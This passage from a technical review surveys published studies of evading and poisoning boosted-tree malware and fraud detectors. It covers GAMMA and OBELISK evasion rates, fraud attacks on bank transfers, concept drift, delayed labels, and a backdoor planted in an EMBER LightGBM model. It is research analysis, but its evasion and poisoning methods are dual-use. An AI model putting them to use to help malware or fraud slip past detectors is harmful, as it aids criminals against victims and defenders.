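| Demetrio and colleagues | Public EMBER model | 500 | Up to 510 queries | Detection fell to 14% at the lowest |
| Song and colleagues | EMBER model from a 2019 competition | 5,000 | 60 tries | 74.4% passed |
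| Košťál and Jureček | EMBER model trained on 2018 data | 18,750 and 25,204 | Varied by tool | 98.4% and 92.2% passed |

The attacks did get better, but the rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different malware and different alert thresholds.

Anderson and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The actions were changes to a file, and the program earned a reward when the file passed. Before the test, it trained on other malware for up to 50,000 changes. The training hardly helped, and nearly all of the success came from the changes themselves. Choosing changes at random got 9% to 23% of the files through, and the trained program did at most three percentage points better in any group. Each group had 200 files or fewer, so the difference was six files at most.

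GAMMA, the attack by Demetrio and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm. It tries a batch of altered files, keeps the best, combines and varies them, and repeats. "Best" means the lowest value of

model's score + λ × bytes added

where λ sets how much the attacker minds a bigger file. (It has nothing to do with the λ in XGBoost's leaf weights.) With about 500 queries, the model still detected 57% of the files when the additions averaged 356 kilobytes. This fell to 22% at 643 kilobytes and 14% at about 1.2 megabytes. The model's threshold gave a false positive rate of 3.9%, far stricter on suspicious files than most products could afford to be, so a lax threshold doesn't explain these results.

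Hiding the score barely protected the model. When GAMMA received only the label "malicious" or "harmless", detection after 500 queries was 21%, compared with 22% when it received the score and used a moderate size penalty. Its additions were about 30% larger without the score. Just 30 queries reduced detection to 31%.

Song and colleagues' program records how often each change, together with the content it adds, has helped files pass. It usually picks changes with a good record, but sometimes tries a less familiar one in case it works better. When a file passes, the program removes every unnecessary change so that it credits only the useful ones. Often just one or two remained. For the EMBER model, the added content mattered most, and changes of only a few bytes had almost no effect.

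In the same test, a version of GAMMA that couldn't see the EMBER model's scores got 50.0% of the files past it, and Anderson and colleagues' software did worst. GAMMA did considerably better in its own paper, which shows how much a success rate depends on the malware, the target and the number of tries. Earlier tools listed in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) had success rates between 15% and 80% against EMBER and similar tree models.

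Song and colleagues' target model came from the 2019 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. Such competitions have given researchers common models to attack. The OBELISK study, discussed below, also uses a public EMBER model from one of them.

Košťál and Jureček ran five attack tools in six configurations and kept the best result for each file, which partly explains their very high evasion rates. The target model's age also contributed. It was trained on 2018 data and detected only 42% of the unmodified malware in the larger of their two collections, while the EMBER2024 model detected 97.6%. The tools also had relatively little success against EMBER2024, though the paper doesn't give a rate. So even if an attack almost always works on the old model, it may not work well on a detector trained on recent data.

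### Whether the altered files still run

The changes in these tests are supposed to leave a program's function intact, but when Anderson and colleagues checked ten of their altered files, only eight ran properly. Some malware deliberately breaks the rules of the Windows file format, and a tool designed to edit well-formed files can damage it.

Song and colleagues tested this more closely by applying single changes to 50 malware samples, running the results in an isolated environment and comparing their behaviour with that of the originals. Only 93 of the 253 files altered with Anderson and colleagues' software (37%) behaved the same, compared with 217 of the 225 altered with Song and colleagues' own more careful versions of the changes (96%). Their attack also checks each finished file and starts again from the original if its behaviour has changed. This makes their 74.4% the most convincing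 of the high success rates.

Košťál and Jureček did not check whether their files worked, but they found that one tool had returned the same output for hundreds of different inputs, and they removed those files. If the remaining files worked as often as in Anderson and colleagues' small check, the 98.4% success rate would drop to about 79%. If they worked as often as Song and colleagues found for that same software, it would drop to 36%. Neither figure is a good estimate, because most of the files came from other tools, but the range shows how much the success rate can depend on whether the files still work, which many studies don't check.

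### Trees against neural networks

Attackers have generally found tree models harder to evade than MalConv, the neural network usually used for comparison in this research. MalConv reads a file's raw bytes instead of prepared features. In Song and colleagues' test, 97.7% of the malware got past MalConv, compared with 74.4% for the trees.

*Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware* (2024) used more recent files and reached the same conclusion. Before any attack, LightGBM detected 87.2% of the malware and MalConv 62.2%, with false positive rates of 1.3% and 1.5%. Of the five attacks tested, GAMMA was the most effective overall, although no attack did best against both models. GAMMA also changed the files the most, and the attacks that changed them least were the least effective.

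The broadest comparison is *EXE-Bench*, for which Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same EMBER files, one a LightGBM model and the rest neural networks. They altered programs from a set of 5,000, with up to 500 queries per attack, and gave each detector a robustness score from 0 to 1 based on how well it held up as the changes grew. LightGBM's boosted trees scored highest, at 0.80, and the neural network MalConv scored 0.18.

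The benchmark also tested each detector on files prepared to fool other detectors, and it mixed small changes with large ones, so the trees' score of 0.80 doesn't mean they would stop 80% of attacks aimed at them. One neural network, BBDnn, scored 0.79, so the results don't show that trees are always harder to evade than neural networks. BBDnn reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it may not read much of the added content.

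### The OBELISK study

Antivirus products don't usually rely on a single model. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a layered detector called OBELISK out of public components and attacked the whole system. A file can go through three stages:

- **Signatures.** A set of 236 public rules looks for patterns from known malware, and a separate list identifies known Windows files. A match settles the verdict.
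- **Trees.** An XGBoost model with 1,000 trees scores the file's EMBER features.
- **Behaviour.** A neural network called Nebula judges what the file does in an emulator.

In the standard version, the tree model can block a file but can't clear it. Everything it doesn't block goes to the emulator, including most harmless software, and the average file takes at least four seconds. In the faster versions, the tree model can also clear files. It blocks a file if the probability of malware is at least 1 − δ, clears it if the probability is at most δ, and sends only the uncertain cases to the emulator. (Here δ is a probability, not the change in features it stood for earlier.) Most of these versions were about ten times as fast as the standard one.

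Some versions also cut training time by training the later stages only on files that the earlier stages had not settled. The savings were large because emulating a file takes about 8 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second to extract its EMBER features. The version quickest to train still detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

Ponte and colleagues then prepared attacks by only adding content to 700 malware samples, 100 from each of seven families. They considered four attackers, who differed in what they had extracted from the detector. An attacker without OBELISK's tree model used the public EMBER model from the evasion competition as a surrogate. The last column gives the approximate share of attacks that signatures stopped in the standard version.

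| What the attacker has | How the attacker prepares files | Stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signatures nor trees | Against the surrogate | 75% |
| Signatures only | Against the signatures and the surrogate | 25% |
| Trees only | Against OBELISK's tree model | 75% |
| Signatures and trees | Against both | 25% |

These attackers are fairly realistic, since vendors often install signatures and small models on customers' computers. A surrogate can also work well in place of the real model. Song and colleagues found that more than 80% of the files that fooled one of their two machine-learning models also fooled the other. None of the four attackers knew OBELISK's alert thresholds.

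All of these were transfer attacks, because preparing files against the complete system would have meant waiting for the emulator on every attempt. Ponte and colleagues expect that attacks prepared against the complete system would work at least as well, so their results make OBELISK look more robust than it is.

Ponte and colleagues attribute the fall from 75% to 25% to the added content. A piece of a harmless program can match a signature by chance, and an attacker who has the signatures can avoid such pieces. In ordinary use, the signatures correctly classified about 13% of the test files. If nearly all of those were malicious, the signatures caught roughly 28% of the malware, which is close to the 25% that remained. Attackers who knew the signatures therefore seem mainly to have avoided the extra detections that careless additions had caused.

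OBELISK's signatures were easy to obtain because they came from public collections. A vendor's private signatures would take more effort to extract, so the 25% figure applies to a product only after an attacker has extracted them.

### When the tree model can clear a file alone

Letting the tree model clear files gives attackers a way to skip the behaviour model. A file skips it if the tree model gives it a malware probability below δ. With the highest δ in the study, about 3.7%, the trees' score must fall below about −3.3 in log-odds. With a moderate δ of about 0.3%, the file has to look much more harmless, with a score below about −5.8.

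The standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker, and the versions that trained both later stages on reduced data were the least robust. Among the faster versions, robustness was highest at moderate values of δ. A very low δ sends almost everything to the behaviour model, which is less accurate than the trees, while a high δ makes the shortcut too easy to take. At the moderate setting, even the weakest family's detection rate under attack averaged less than 10% below the standard version's. Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard version only where users can wait several seconds for a verdict.

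The behaviour model added little protection even when it examined a file. At the highest δ, it had only 3,373 training records, down from 67,611, and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. It did better with the full training data but still added little.

The behaviour model would probably have missed most of the altered files that got past it even in their original form, because the added content never runs and so should barely change how a file behaves. A commercial product with a better behaviour model, or one that runs files in a full virtual machine, might catch more of them. On the other hand, Ponte and colleagues did not try to disguise what the malware did when it ran, because they found no stable public software for such attacks. They also left out files that the emulator could not process, which a real product would have to block or allow.

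Even an unsuccessful attack can slow the defender's system. Added content makes files take longer to analyse, and if the signatures don't catch a file and the trees can't decide whether it is malware, it goes to the emulator, the slowest part of the system. An attacker might overload the detector by sending many such files. Ponte and colleagues plan to study this possibility next.

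## Can fraudsters shape payments to pass?

Fraudsters can often find a payment that a boosted-tree model will approve, at least in simulations. Success rates in published tests range from 100%, for attackers who could try their changes on the model, to 14% in a small trial against a live fraud system. Unlike a malware author, who can edit any part of a file, a fraudster fills in only some of the fields that a bank's model scores. The attacker's success depends largely on whether the model relies on those fields.

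### What a fraudster can change

The table sorts some typical fields by how much power a fraudster has over them.

| | Card payment | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Can choose | Amount, time, merchant | Loan amount, purpose, stated income |
| May know but can't change | Card brand, issuing country | Age, personal status |
| Usually can't see or change | Past payments, recent fraud at the shop's terminal | Credit-bureau records, the lender's internal scores |

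Banks also compute aggregates, which are counts, totals and averages of past payments. Paladini, Monti and colleagues explain in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* that an attacker can submit only a raw payment, with a few details such as the amount, recipient and time. The bank's software then combines it with the customer's history. A search in feature space can therefore produce impossible combinations, such as two payments in the last day with a total of 900 and an average of 200, when the average would have to be 450.

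Each fraudulent payment also changes how the next one looks to the model. If a customer has sent S in the past 24 hours, a new payment of amount a raises the total to S + a. The fraudster can reduce S only by waiting for earlier payments to drop out of the 24-hour window.

In the three-tree model from earlier, a 10-day-old account can make payments of up to 200, as long as it makes no more than 3 in an hour. A thief who wants 2,400 needs 12 payments, which would take just over three hours. If the bank adds a tree that blocks any payment that takes the day's total above 1,000, the thief can still make all 12 payments, but they would take more than two days. The attack would be worth less because the customer would have much longer to notice it.

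Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, a paper with a co-author at the payment firm Worldline, describe several other obstacles:

- **Limited attempts.** Stolen cards cost money, and a bank may block a card after a suspicious payment. Few fraudsters can afford the hundreds of queries per input that some attacks on malware detectors use.
- **Delayed replies.** The immediate reply is often just "accepted" or "declined". Even an accepted payment may lead an investigator to block the card later, so the fraudster can't be sure that it worked.
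- **Hidden features.** A fraudster has no way to know how much fraud a shop's terminal has seen in the past few days.
- **A moving target.** Banks update their models as customers' habits change, so a pattern that worked last month may fail now.

A fraudster with unlimited cards could avoid some of these problems by using each card once. Lunghi and colleagues ask how many cards would be enough to pose a realistic threat, but do not have an answer.

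### From a loan model to a live system

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) reports the highest success rate against boosted trees. The Sony researchers trained an XGBoost model on 1,000 loan applications from a public German dataset, with rejected applications standing in for fraud. With an alert threshold of 0.192, the model caught 82 of the risky applications in the test set (91%), but fewer than half of its rejections were correct.

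Three standard attacks, including ZOO and HopSkipJump, failed completely at first because the attack software stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, still far above the lender's threshold. When Cartella and colleagues set the attacks to use the lender's threshold, all three had a 100% success rate.

But many of the altered applications made no sense. With HopSkipJump, 87% of the new values were unrealistic. The attacks still succeeded every time when the researchers rounded the values to ones that could occur and prevented changes to four fields: credit history, personal status and sex, guarantors, and age.

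They also changed how the attacks measured distance, to steer them away from ten fields that a loan officer would probably check. In one attack, this cut the number of changes to those fields from 592 to 214 across the whole set. (Most attacks on image classifiers have to keep their changes small for a similar reason, since a person might look at the picture.)

The 100% rate depends on generous assumptions about what an applicant can change. In one example, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127, but a lender might well check that field against bank records. The study also did not measure whether the altered loan was still worth having. An applicant who has to ask for a much smaller loan to evade the model may gain little.

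The attacks also had no fixed limit on the size of a change. This may explain why ZOO worked here but failed against the phishing model in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests, which allowed only small changes.

Cartella and colleagues then tested a fraud system in actual use by submitting 44 fraudulent transactions they had altered using a surrogate model. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals, but automatically accepted only 6 (13.6%). With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%.

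This result suggests that an attack is much less effective when the fraudster can't test it on the real model. The researchers did not disclose what the system was for or what kind of model it used, so the result isn't specifically about boosted trees.

### How much money gets through

Researchers at Politecnico di Milano have measured attacks on bank transfers in euros. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) disguised frauds by imitating customers' normal behaviour. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested a more general attack on several detectors, including an XGBoost model with 200 trees.

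The researchers had two sets of real transfers from the same banking group, about a million in all. They trained the attacker's surrogate on the older set and the bank's detectors on the newer one. They had removed any fraud from the data, so they worked with banking experts to create artificial frauds for training and testing. Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores.

The simulated attacker had a month of the victim's payment history and could make transfers in the victim's name, for example after infecting the victim's computer. The attacker chose only the amount and time of each transfer. The surrogate model scored each planned transfer, and the attacker submitted only those that passed.

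The table shows the results against XGBoost. The first three columns of results are for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector, and the last is for one with full knowledge. The shares of the planned sum are calculated from the amounts stolen.

| Plan for each victim | Submitted transfers that passed | Victims for whom the bank detected the attack | Planned sum stolen | Planned sum stolen with full knowledge |
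|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 transfers of €2,500 | 80% | 69% | 32% | 59% |
| 10 transfers of €10,000 | 84% | 49% | 32% | 57% |
| 5 transfers of €15,000 | 87% | 26% | 56% | 73% |

The pass rates make the attack look more successful than the sums stolen do, partly because the attacker never submitted many of the planned transfers. The pass rates are also averages over victims, so a victim with two submitted transfers counts as much as one with fifteen. Judging by the sums stolen, only about 54% of all submitted transfers passed in the first plan, and about 80% in the third.

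When the attacker had full knowledge, 100% of submitted transfers passed, because the surrogate was an exact copy of the detector and the attacker submitted only transfers it approved. The attacker found a version to submit for 57% to 73% of the planned transfers, which is a better measure of the attack's success.

The plan with the largest transfers was the hardest to detect. One likely reason is that five transfers give the detector fewer chances to flag one than twenty do, and depart less from the customer's usual number of payments. Splitting a theft into small amounts may therefore make it easier to detect if the model uses payment frequency.

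Knowing the bank's features or having its training data gave attackers no consistent advantage. The type of detector mattered more. When the attacker knew nothing about the detector, 60% to 63% of submitted transfers passed a random forest with the same features, while 98% to 100% passed logistic regression.

These results probably overstate the threat to a real bank. Carminati and colleagues note that the attacker needs a large set of bank records, which are very hard to get, and that banks have more data and retrain their models regularly. But the bank's detectors learned from artificial frauds, and nobody knows how closely those resemble real ones.

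An attack can also have a high pass rate but steal very little. Biarese (2023), in *AdvBench*, a master's thesis from the same university, tested nine attacks on an XGBoost detector over eight simulated weeks. In one comparison, 98% of one attack's submitted frauds passed and it stole about €50,000, while another attack had a 92% pass rate and stole €2.29 million. Biarese attributes the difference between the two types of attack to their surrogate models. The less profitable type used a neural network that rejected candidate frauds too readily. The detector retrained every two weeks on payments it had accepted, so these sums also partly reflect poisoning.

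### Learning from accepted and declined payments

All the attacks so far rely on a surrogate or on free access to the model. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, tested an attacker with neither, who learns only by committing frauds and seeing which ones go through. They write a payment as

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

where x_c contains the features the attacker controls, x_k those the attacker knows but can't change, and x_u those the attacker can't see. A reinforcement-learning program looks at x_k, chooses x_c and submits the payment. It earns a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not, then adjusts its choices.

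The fraudster's program has no original payment to stay close to, and it doesn't need to make its frauds look normal to a person, since investigators see only the most suspicious payments. But every experiment is a real attempt at fraud, so the program has to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that work.

The targets were a random forest and a neural network, not boosted trees. Each worked alongside a rule that rejected extreme values. On simulated card payments, an attacker who controlled every feature, including the aggregates, got 15% of the first 300 payments past the forest. Over 4,000 attempts, the average rose to 75%. That average was 28% when the attacker could not control the customer's and terminal's aggregates.

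That 28% is only a modest gain, because the forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds anyway. The drop from 75% is also larger than it looks if the bank blocks a card at the first declined payment. With a chance q that each payment passes, independently of the others, the average number of accepted payments per card is

q / (1 − q)

This gives 3 payments per card at 75%, but only about 0.4 at 28%.

The simulation still made the attack easier in several ways. Replies came immediately, earlier payments did not affect later ones, and a real attacker would need many cards to make 4,000 attempts. The reward also ignored the amount, so a €1 payment counted as much as a €1,000 one. Lunghi and colleagues say the program would need further changes before it could threaten a real system.

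### Impossible records and missing tests

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the rules of a test affect its result. It uses four public datasets: anonymised card payments, the IEEE-CIS online payments described earlier, simulated card payments, and loans from Lending Club. The loan data records defaults, which are not necessarily fraud.

A valid record has to obey certain rules. For example, a loan's monthly instalment must match its other terms:

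instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where L is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,500 without changing the instalment to 315.54, the record contradicts itself and the lender's software can reject it before the model sees it.

Zeng and colleagues compared three attack protocols. The first ignores the rules that make a record valid. The second runs the same attack and then filters out invalid records. The third applies the rules during the attack by repairing the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment. A stricter version of the third also uses a mask, a list of the features that an attacker could really change. A borrower can change the stated income or the loan's purpose, but not a credit-bureau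 record.

Under all three protocols, no numerical feature could change by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The main attack on trees was Square Attack, the random search described earlier. The table shows its results against XGBoost, including PR-AUC for the first and second protocols.

| Dataset | Share of fraud or defaults | PR-AUC without rules | Altered records that were valid | PR-AUC after filtering |
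|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised card payments | 0.17% | 0.774 | 100% | 0.774 |
| IEEE-CIS | 3.5% | 0.037 | 3.2% | 0.548 |
| Lending Club | 20.0% | 0.179 | 24.3% | 0.360 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.6% | 0.109 | 19.5% | 0.678 |

In the IEEE-CIS test without rules, the trees' PR-AUC fell to 0.037, almost no better than random guessing, which would give about 0.035. But only about 3% of the altered records were valid.

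Many of the invalid payments probably had impossible category values. The dataset stores a card's type as a set of yes-or-no columns, and an attack can change a 1 to 0.9, a value no real payment has. A tree can split anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.9 may fall on the "no" side.

XGBoost's score of 0.548 after filtering is weak evidence that it withstood the valid attacks. Zeng and colleagues describe the filter as discarding invalid records, but it appears to have put the original records back. In another test on IEEE-CIS, none of the altered records was valid, yet the neural network's PR-AUC after filtering was 0.433, the same as before the attack. If the filter worked the same way for XGBoost, about 97% of the records used to calculate the 0.548 were unchanged.

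This also undermines the paper's comparison of models. XGBoost was the weakest of three models on IEEE-CIS without rules and the strongest after filtering, but the ranking after filtering may mostly reflect how well the models perform when nobody attacks them.

The anonymised card data is weak evidence for or against fraudsters being able to shape payments to pass. Its columns have no known meaning, so there were no rules about valid payments for the attacks to break. Zeng and colleagues used only a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, leaving about ten frauds in the test set. Square Attack hardly affected XGBoost on this data, but HopSkipJump reduced its PR-AUC to 0.002.

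The third protocol is the most realistic, because a competent fraudster would not waste attempts on impossible records. Zeng and colleagues ran it on the neural network with an attack that follows the slope of the score. This attack can't work directly on trees, and the researchers did not run a version of the third protocol on XGBoost alone, so the most useful number for a bank that relies on boosted trees is missing.

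### When the model relies on what a fraudster can change

The neural network's results still show why the list of changeable features matters. The table gives the number of predictions that changed on valid records, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Filtering afterwards | Rules within the attack | Rules and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
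| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The jump from 3.7 to 2,832.3 on Lending Club is the paper's main result. It shows that filtering can make a weak model look safe when the attack has produced too many invalid records. But the count covers changed predictions in both directions, so it may include good loans the model rejected as well as bad ones it approved.

The attack on Lending Club did better with the mask, even though the mask gave it fewer features to change. This is probably because the repairs fixed only the instalment, so without the mask the attack kept breaking other rules. Counting invalid records, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the mask, but locking the other features made every altered record valid.

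On IEEE-CIS, the attack changed roughly 200 predictions without the mask, about half of them on valid records. With the mask, it changed about four, and the network's PR-AUC fell only slightly, from 0.433 before any attack to 0.412. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the overlap between the features an attacker can change and those the model relies on. The borrower on Lending Club could change features that mattered a great deal to the model, while the attacker on IEEE-CIS could not change most of the useful information.

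For a single payment, this comes down to the lowest score the fraudster can reach:

lowest score = minimum of score(x_c, x_k, x_u) over every possible x_c

If the lowest score the fraudster can reach is still above the alert threshold, the fraudster cannot get that payment through. In the three-tree example, this happens when the fraudster can change only the amount. A feature is a weakness only if the fraudster can change it and the change affects the trees' output.

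Models trained on the same data can differ in how much they rely on features a fraudster can change. In the FRAUD-RLA tests, locking the aggregates, which summarise the customer's and terminal's history, cut the attack's success against the random forest to 28%, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time against the neural network. The forest probably relied more on that history, while the network was easier to fool through the details of the payment itself. A bank therefore can't assume that locking the same features will protect both kinds of model.

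Another reason for caution comes from a *FraudBench* test of a model that averages the predictions of XGBoost, logistic regression and the neural network. With rules and the mask in force, the combined model's PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS was 0.030, slightly worse than guessing, although the neural network alone had held up well. The combined model had scored higher, at 0.063, under Square Attack with no rules. An attacker with fewer options shouldn't do better, so the two tests probably differed in attack strength. The paper doesn't explain the result, and we can't tell from it whether XGBoost was the weak part.

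The limit of 0.1 standard deviations, like other distances in feature space, is a poor measure of how difficult or expensive a change is for a fraudster. The limit also rules out any change of category. An attack can lower a 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1, so the repair step always restores the original category. The tests with built-in rules therefore exclude switching to a different type of product, which may be one of the easiest changes to make in practice.

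## What risks come with constant retraining?

Operators retrain fraud and malware models because criminals and ordinary customers keep changing what they do, and an old model gets worse at telling them apart. But outsiders supply part of the new training data, so an attacker can influence what the model learns. In one test on boosted trees, planting 1% of the training files let nearly all malware with a hidden mark get past the model. The attack was much weaker when the researchers allowed only changes that work in real files.

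### How detectors go out of date

Concept drift is a change in the data over time that makes a trained model less accurate. The inputs may change, as when customers start to shop abroad more often, or an input may come to mean something different. For example, a ten-year-old account is a weaker sign of honesty once thieves start taking over old accounts.

A random split between training and test data hides drift in both malware and fraud, because variants of one malware family, or payments from one fraud campaign, end up in both sets. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that unrealistic splits had inflated published results for Android malware detection, where F1 scores reached 0.99.

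The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested malware detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin, a linear model, had an F1 of 0.85 when the apps were split randomly into training and test sets. When it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the next four years in order, its F1 was 0.47. A neural network using the same features dropped from 0.84 to 0.36.

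Retraining recovered much of the loss, but someone had to label the new apps. The table shows the approximate average monthly F1 over the four test years. In the middle two rows, the researchers labelled only the apps the model was least sure about.

| New apps labelled each month | Labels needed in total | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
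| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling every file in the test would take almost seven years, longer than the test lasted, while labelling 1% of them would take 25 days. This is why malware researchers and vendors rely heavily on automatic labels.

Neither of those models uses trees, and Windows malware seems to change more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained boosted trees on EMBER files from the first three months of 2017 and tested them on the following 21 months. The average F1 was 0.80, but recall fell markedly at the start of 2018. Drift explains only part of that fall, because EMBER's makers had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 data.

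*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models, including XGBoost, could tell apart five families of Android malware. Without retraining, the best model was right 84% of the time on average. With constant retraining, even the worst model, XGBoost, reached 93%. Each model learned from only 30 files per family, which may have held XGBoost back.

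Retraining only when the features of new files had visibly shifted worked almost as well as constant retraining. With one such method, a neural network reached 94.8% accuracy with 58% fewer training runs, compared with 96.7% under constant retraining. The researchers tuned all the models on the test files, so these scores are upper limits. Choosing when to retrain is also harder than this result suggests. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) found that the rules in decision trees trained on EMBER2024 changed over time, but whether the change showed up depended strongly on the length of the time window.

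Even splitting training and test files by date is reliable only if the dates are accurate. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, found that the creation date stored in a Windows program is often unreliable, about equally so in harmless and malicious files. They tried to predict when a file had first appeared from its contents, using XGBoost and a neural network, but neither model could order the files by age well enough to be useful. Researchers therefore depend on the date when VirusTotal first received a file. Raff and Kapoor, who work at CrowdStrike, know of files that existed for months or years before reaching VirusTotal or any similar service. Some malware treated as new in a test may therefore be older than the training data, which would make the test too easy.

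Banks publish few comparable figures for fraud models.

### Labels that arrive late or never

A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only through a chargeback, when the customer disputes the payment and the bank reverses it. Fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model's performance.

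If a bank retrains its model on July 1 and waits 120 days for customers to report fraud before training on a payment, it can use payments only up to March 3. The training data would leave out four months of new fraud. If the bank used June's payments as well, it would have to count every undisputed one as genuine. Suppose June had 100 frauds and customers had reported 40 of them. The other 60 would train the model to treat similar payments as genuine.

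Blocked payments cause a different problem because they can't lead to chargebacks. If the model wrongly blocks a certain kind of customer, later data will contain little evidence of the mistake. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as a source of bias separate from label delay, since the model's decisions determine which labels exist.

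One remedy is to let a random sample of flagged payments through and see which turn out to be fraudulent. In the earlier example, a model flagged 1,079 of 100,000 payments, and 80 of the flagged payments were fraudulent. Letting 5% of the flagged payments through would give the bank labels for about 54 of them, but it would also let about four frauds through. The bank could then count each of the 54 payments 20 times in training, to stand for the payments it blocked.

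Software can look for drift without waiting for labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method for very large datasets at American Express. But methods without labels use only the inputs, so they won't detect thieves moving from new accounts to old ones if the overall mix of payments stays the same. Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If 100 flagged payments have an average fraud probability of 0.8, the estimate is that 80 are fraudulent. When drift makes those probabilities wrong, the estimate is also wrong, and usually too optimistic.

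Malware labels arrive faster than fraud labels, but they often come from other companies' products. Vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so they often take labels from services such as VirusTotal, which collect results from many antivirus products. The first EMBER dataset labelled a file malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it. A vendor that trains on such labels inherits its competitors' mistakes, and a file that fools every competitor's product can enter the training data as harmless.

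### A backdoor in the EMBER model

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this supply of files without controlling any labels. The attacker adds a mark, a particular combination of values in a few features, to harmless programs and uploads them. Antivirus products correctly label them harmless. When a vendor trains a model on these files, the model learns to treat the mark as a sign that a file is harmless. The attacker then puts the same mark on malware so that the model will classify it as harmless.

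To choose the features, the researchers used SHAP values to see which ones pushed files' scores most strongly towards "malicious" or "harmless".

The leaf formula from earlier explains why this works on boosted trees. Half of EMBER's training files are malicious, so every file starts at p = 0.5, with h = 0.25 and a g of +0.5 if harmless or −0.5 if malicious. Suppose a leaf in the first tree holds only 6,000 marked harmless files. Then G = 3,000 and H = 1,500, so with λ = 1 the leaf weight is about −2.0 before shrinkage. Marked malware lands in the same leaf, so its score falls by the same amount. If 2,000 ordinary malicious files also had the mark's feature values, the weight would be only about −1.0. A mark is therefore most effective when it is rare in real files, but that also makes it easier to spot.

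The backdoor attack targeted a LightGBM model with 100 trees, trained on 600,000 files. With 6,000 planted files (1% of the training set) and a mark that used eight of the 2,351 features, the retrained model caught less than 3% of the marked malware, while a clean model had detected all of it. With 1,500 planted files, the retrained model still missed more than half. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a normal test would not have revealed the backdoor.

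The researchers got those results by assuming that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. Most of EMBER's features are too hard to control in a real program, and the researchers' software could reliably alter only 17 of them. The table shows how much marked malware the LightGBM model still detected when 1% of the training data was poisoned.

| What the attacker can do | Marked malware still detected |
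|---|---|
| Set any feature, with full knowledge of the model | Under 3% |
| Set any feature, using a surrogate model | About 18% |
| Set 17 features, with full knowledge of the model | 56% |
| Set 17 features, using only the model's answers | 45% |
| Set 17 features, using a surrogate model | 55% |
| Set 17 features in a less conspicuous way, using a surrogate and a fifth of the training data | About 89% |

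Limiting the features hurt the attacker far more than limiting knowledge of the model. The attacker who saw only the model's outputs did slightly better than the one with full knowledge, which suggests that differences of about ten points here may be noise. Doubling the share of planted files to 2% made the 17-feature attack about as effective as the unrestricted attack at 1%.

Marking also broke many files. Severi and colleagues estimate that up to 75% of the harmless files and 47% of the malware they tested would still work after marking. If 44% of the working marked malware gets past the detector, only about a fifth of an arbitrary collection of malware would both work and get past it. An attacker could do better by writing new malware designed to carry the mark.

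### Finding the planted files

Severi and colleagues tried three ways to remove the planted files before training. Clustering identifies tight groups of similar files. The spectral signatures method scores files by how far they lie along the main direction in which the data vary, and discards the highest-scoring 15%. An isolation forest identifies files that are easy to separate from the rest. They tested the defences against two attacks, one using a conspicuous mark and the other using a mark that copied a combination of values already common in harmless files. Both attacks used the 17 features and 6,000 planted files.

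| Defence | Conspicuous mark: planted files removed | Conspicuous mark: malware detected | Blended mark: planted files removed | Blended mark: malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.8% | 0 | 83.2% |
| Clustering | 3,372 | 70.6% | 1,607 | 84.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 66.8% | 328 | 79.3% |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 99.2% | 204 | 83.7% |

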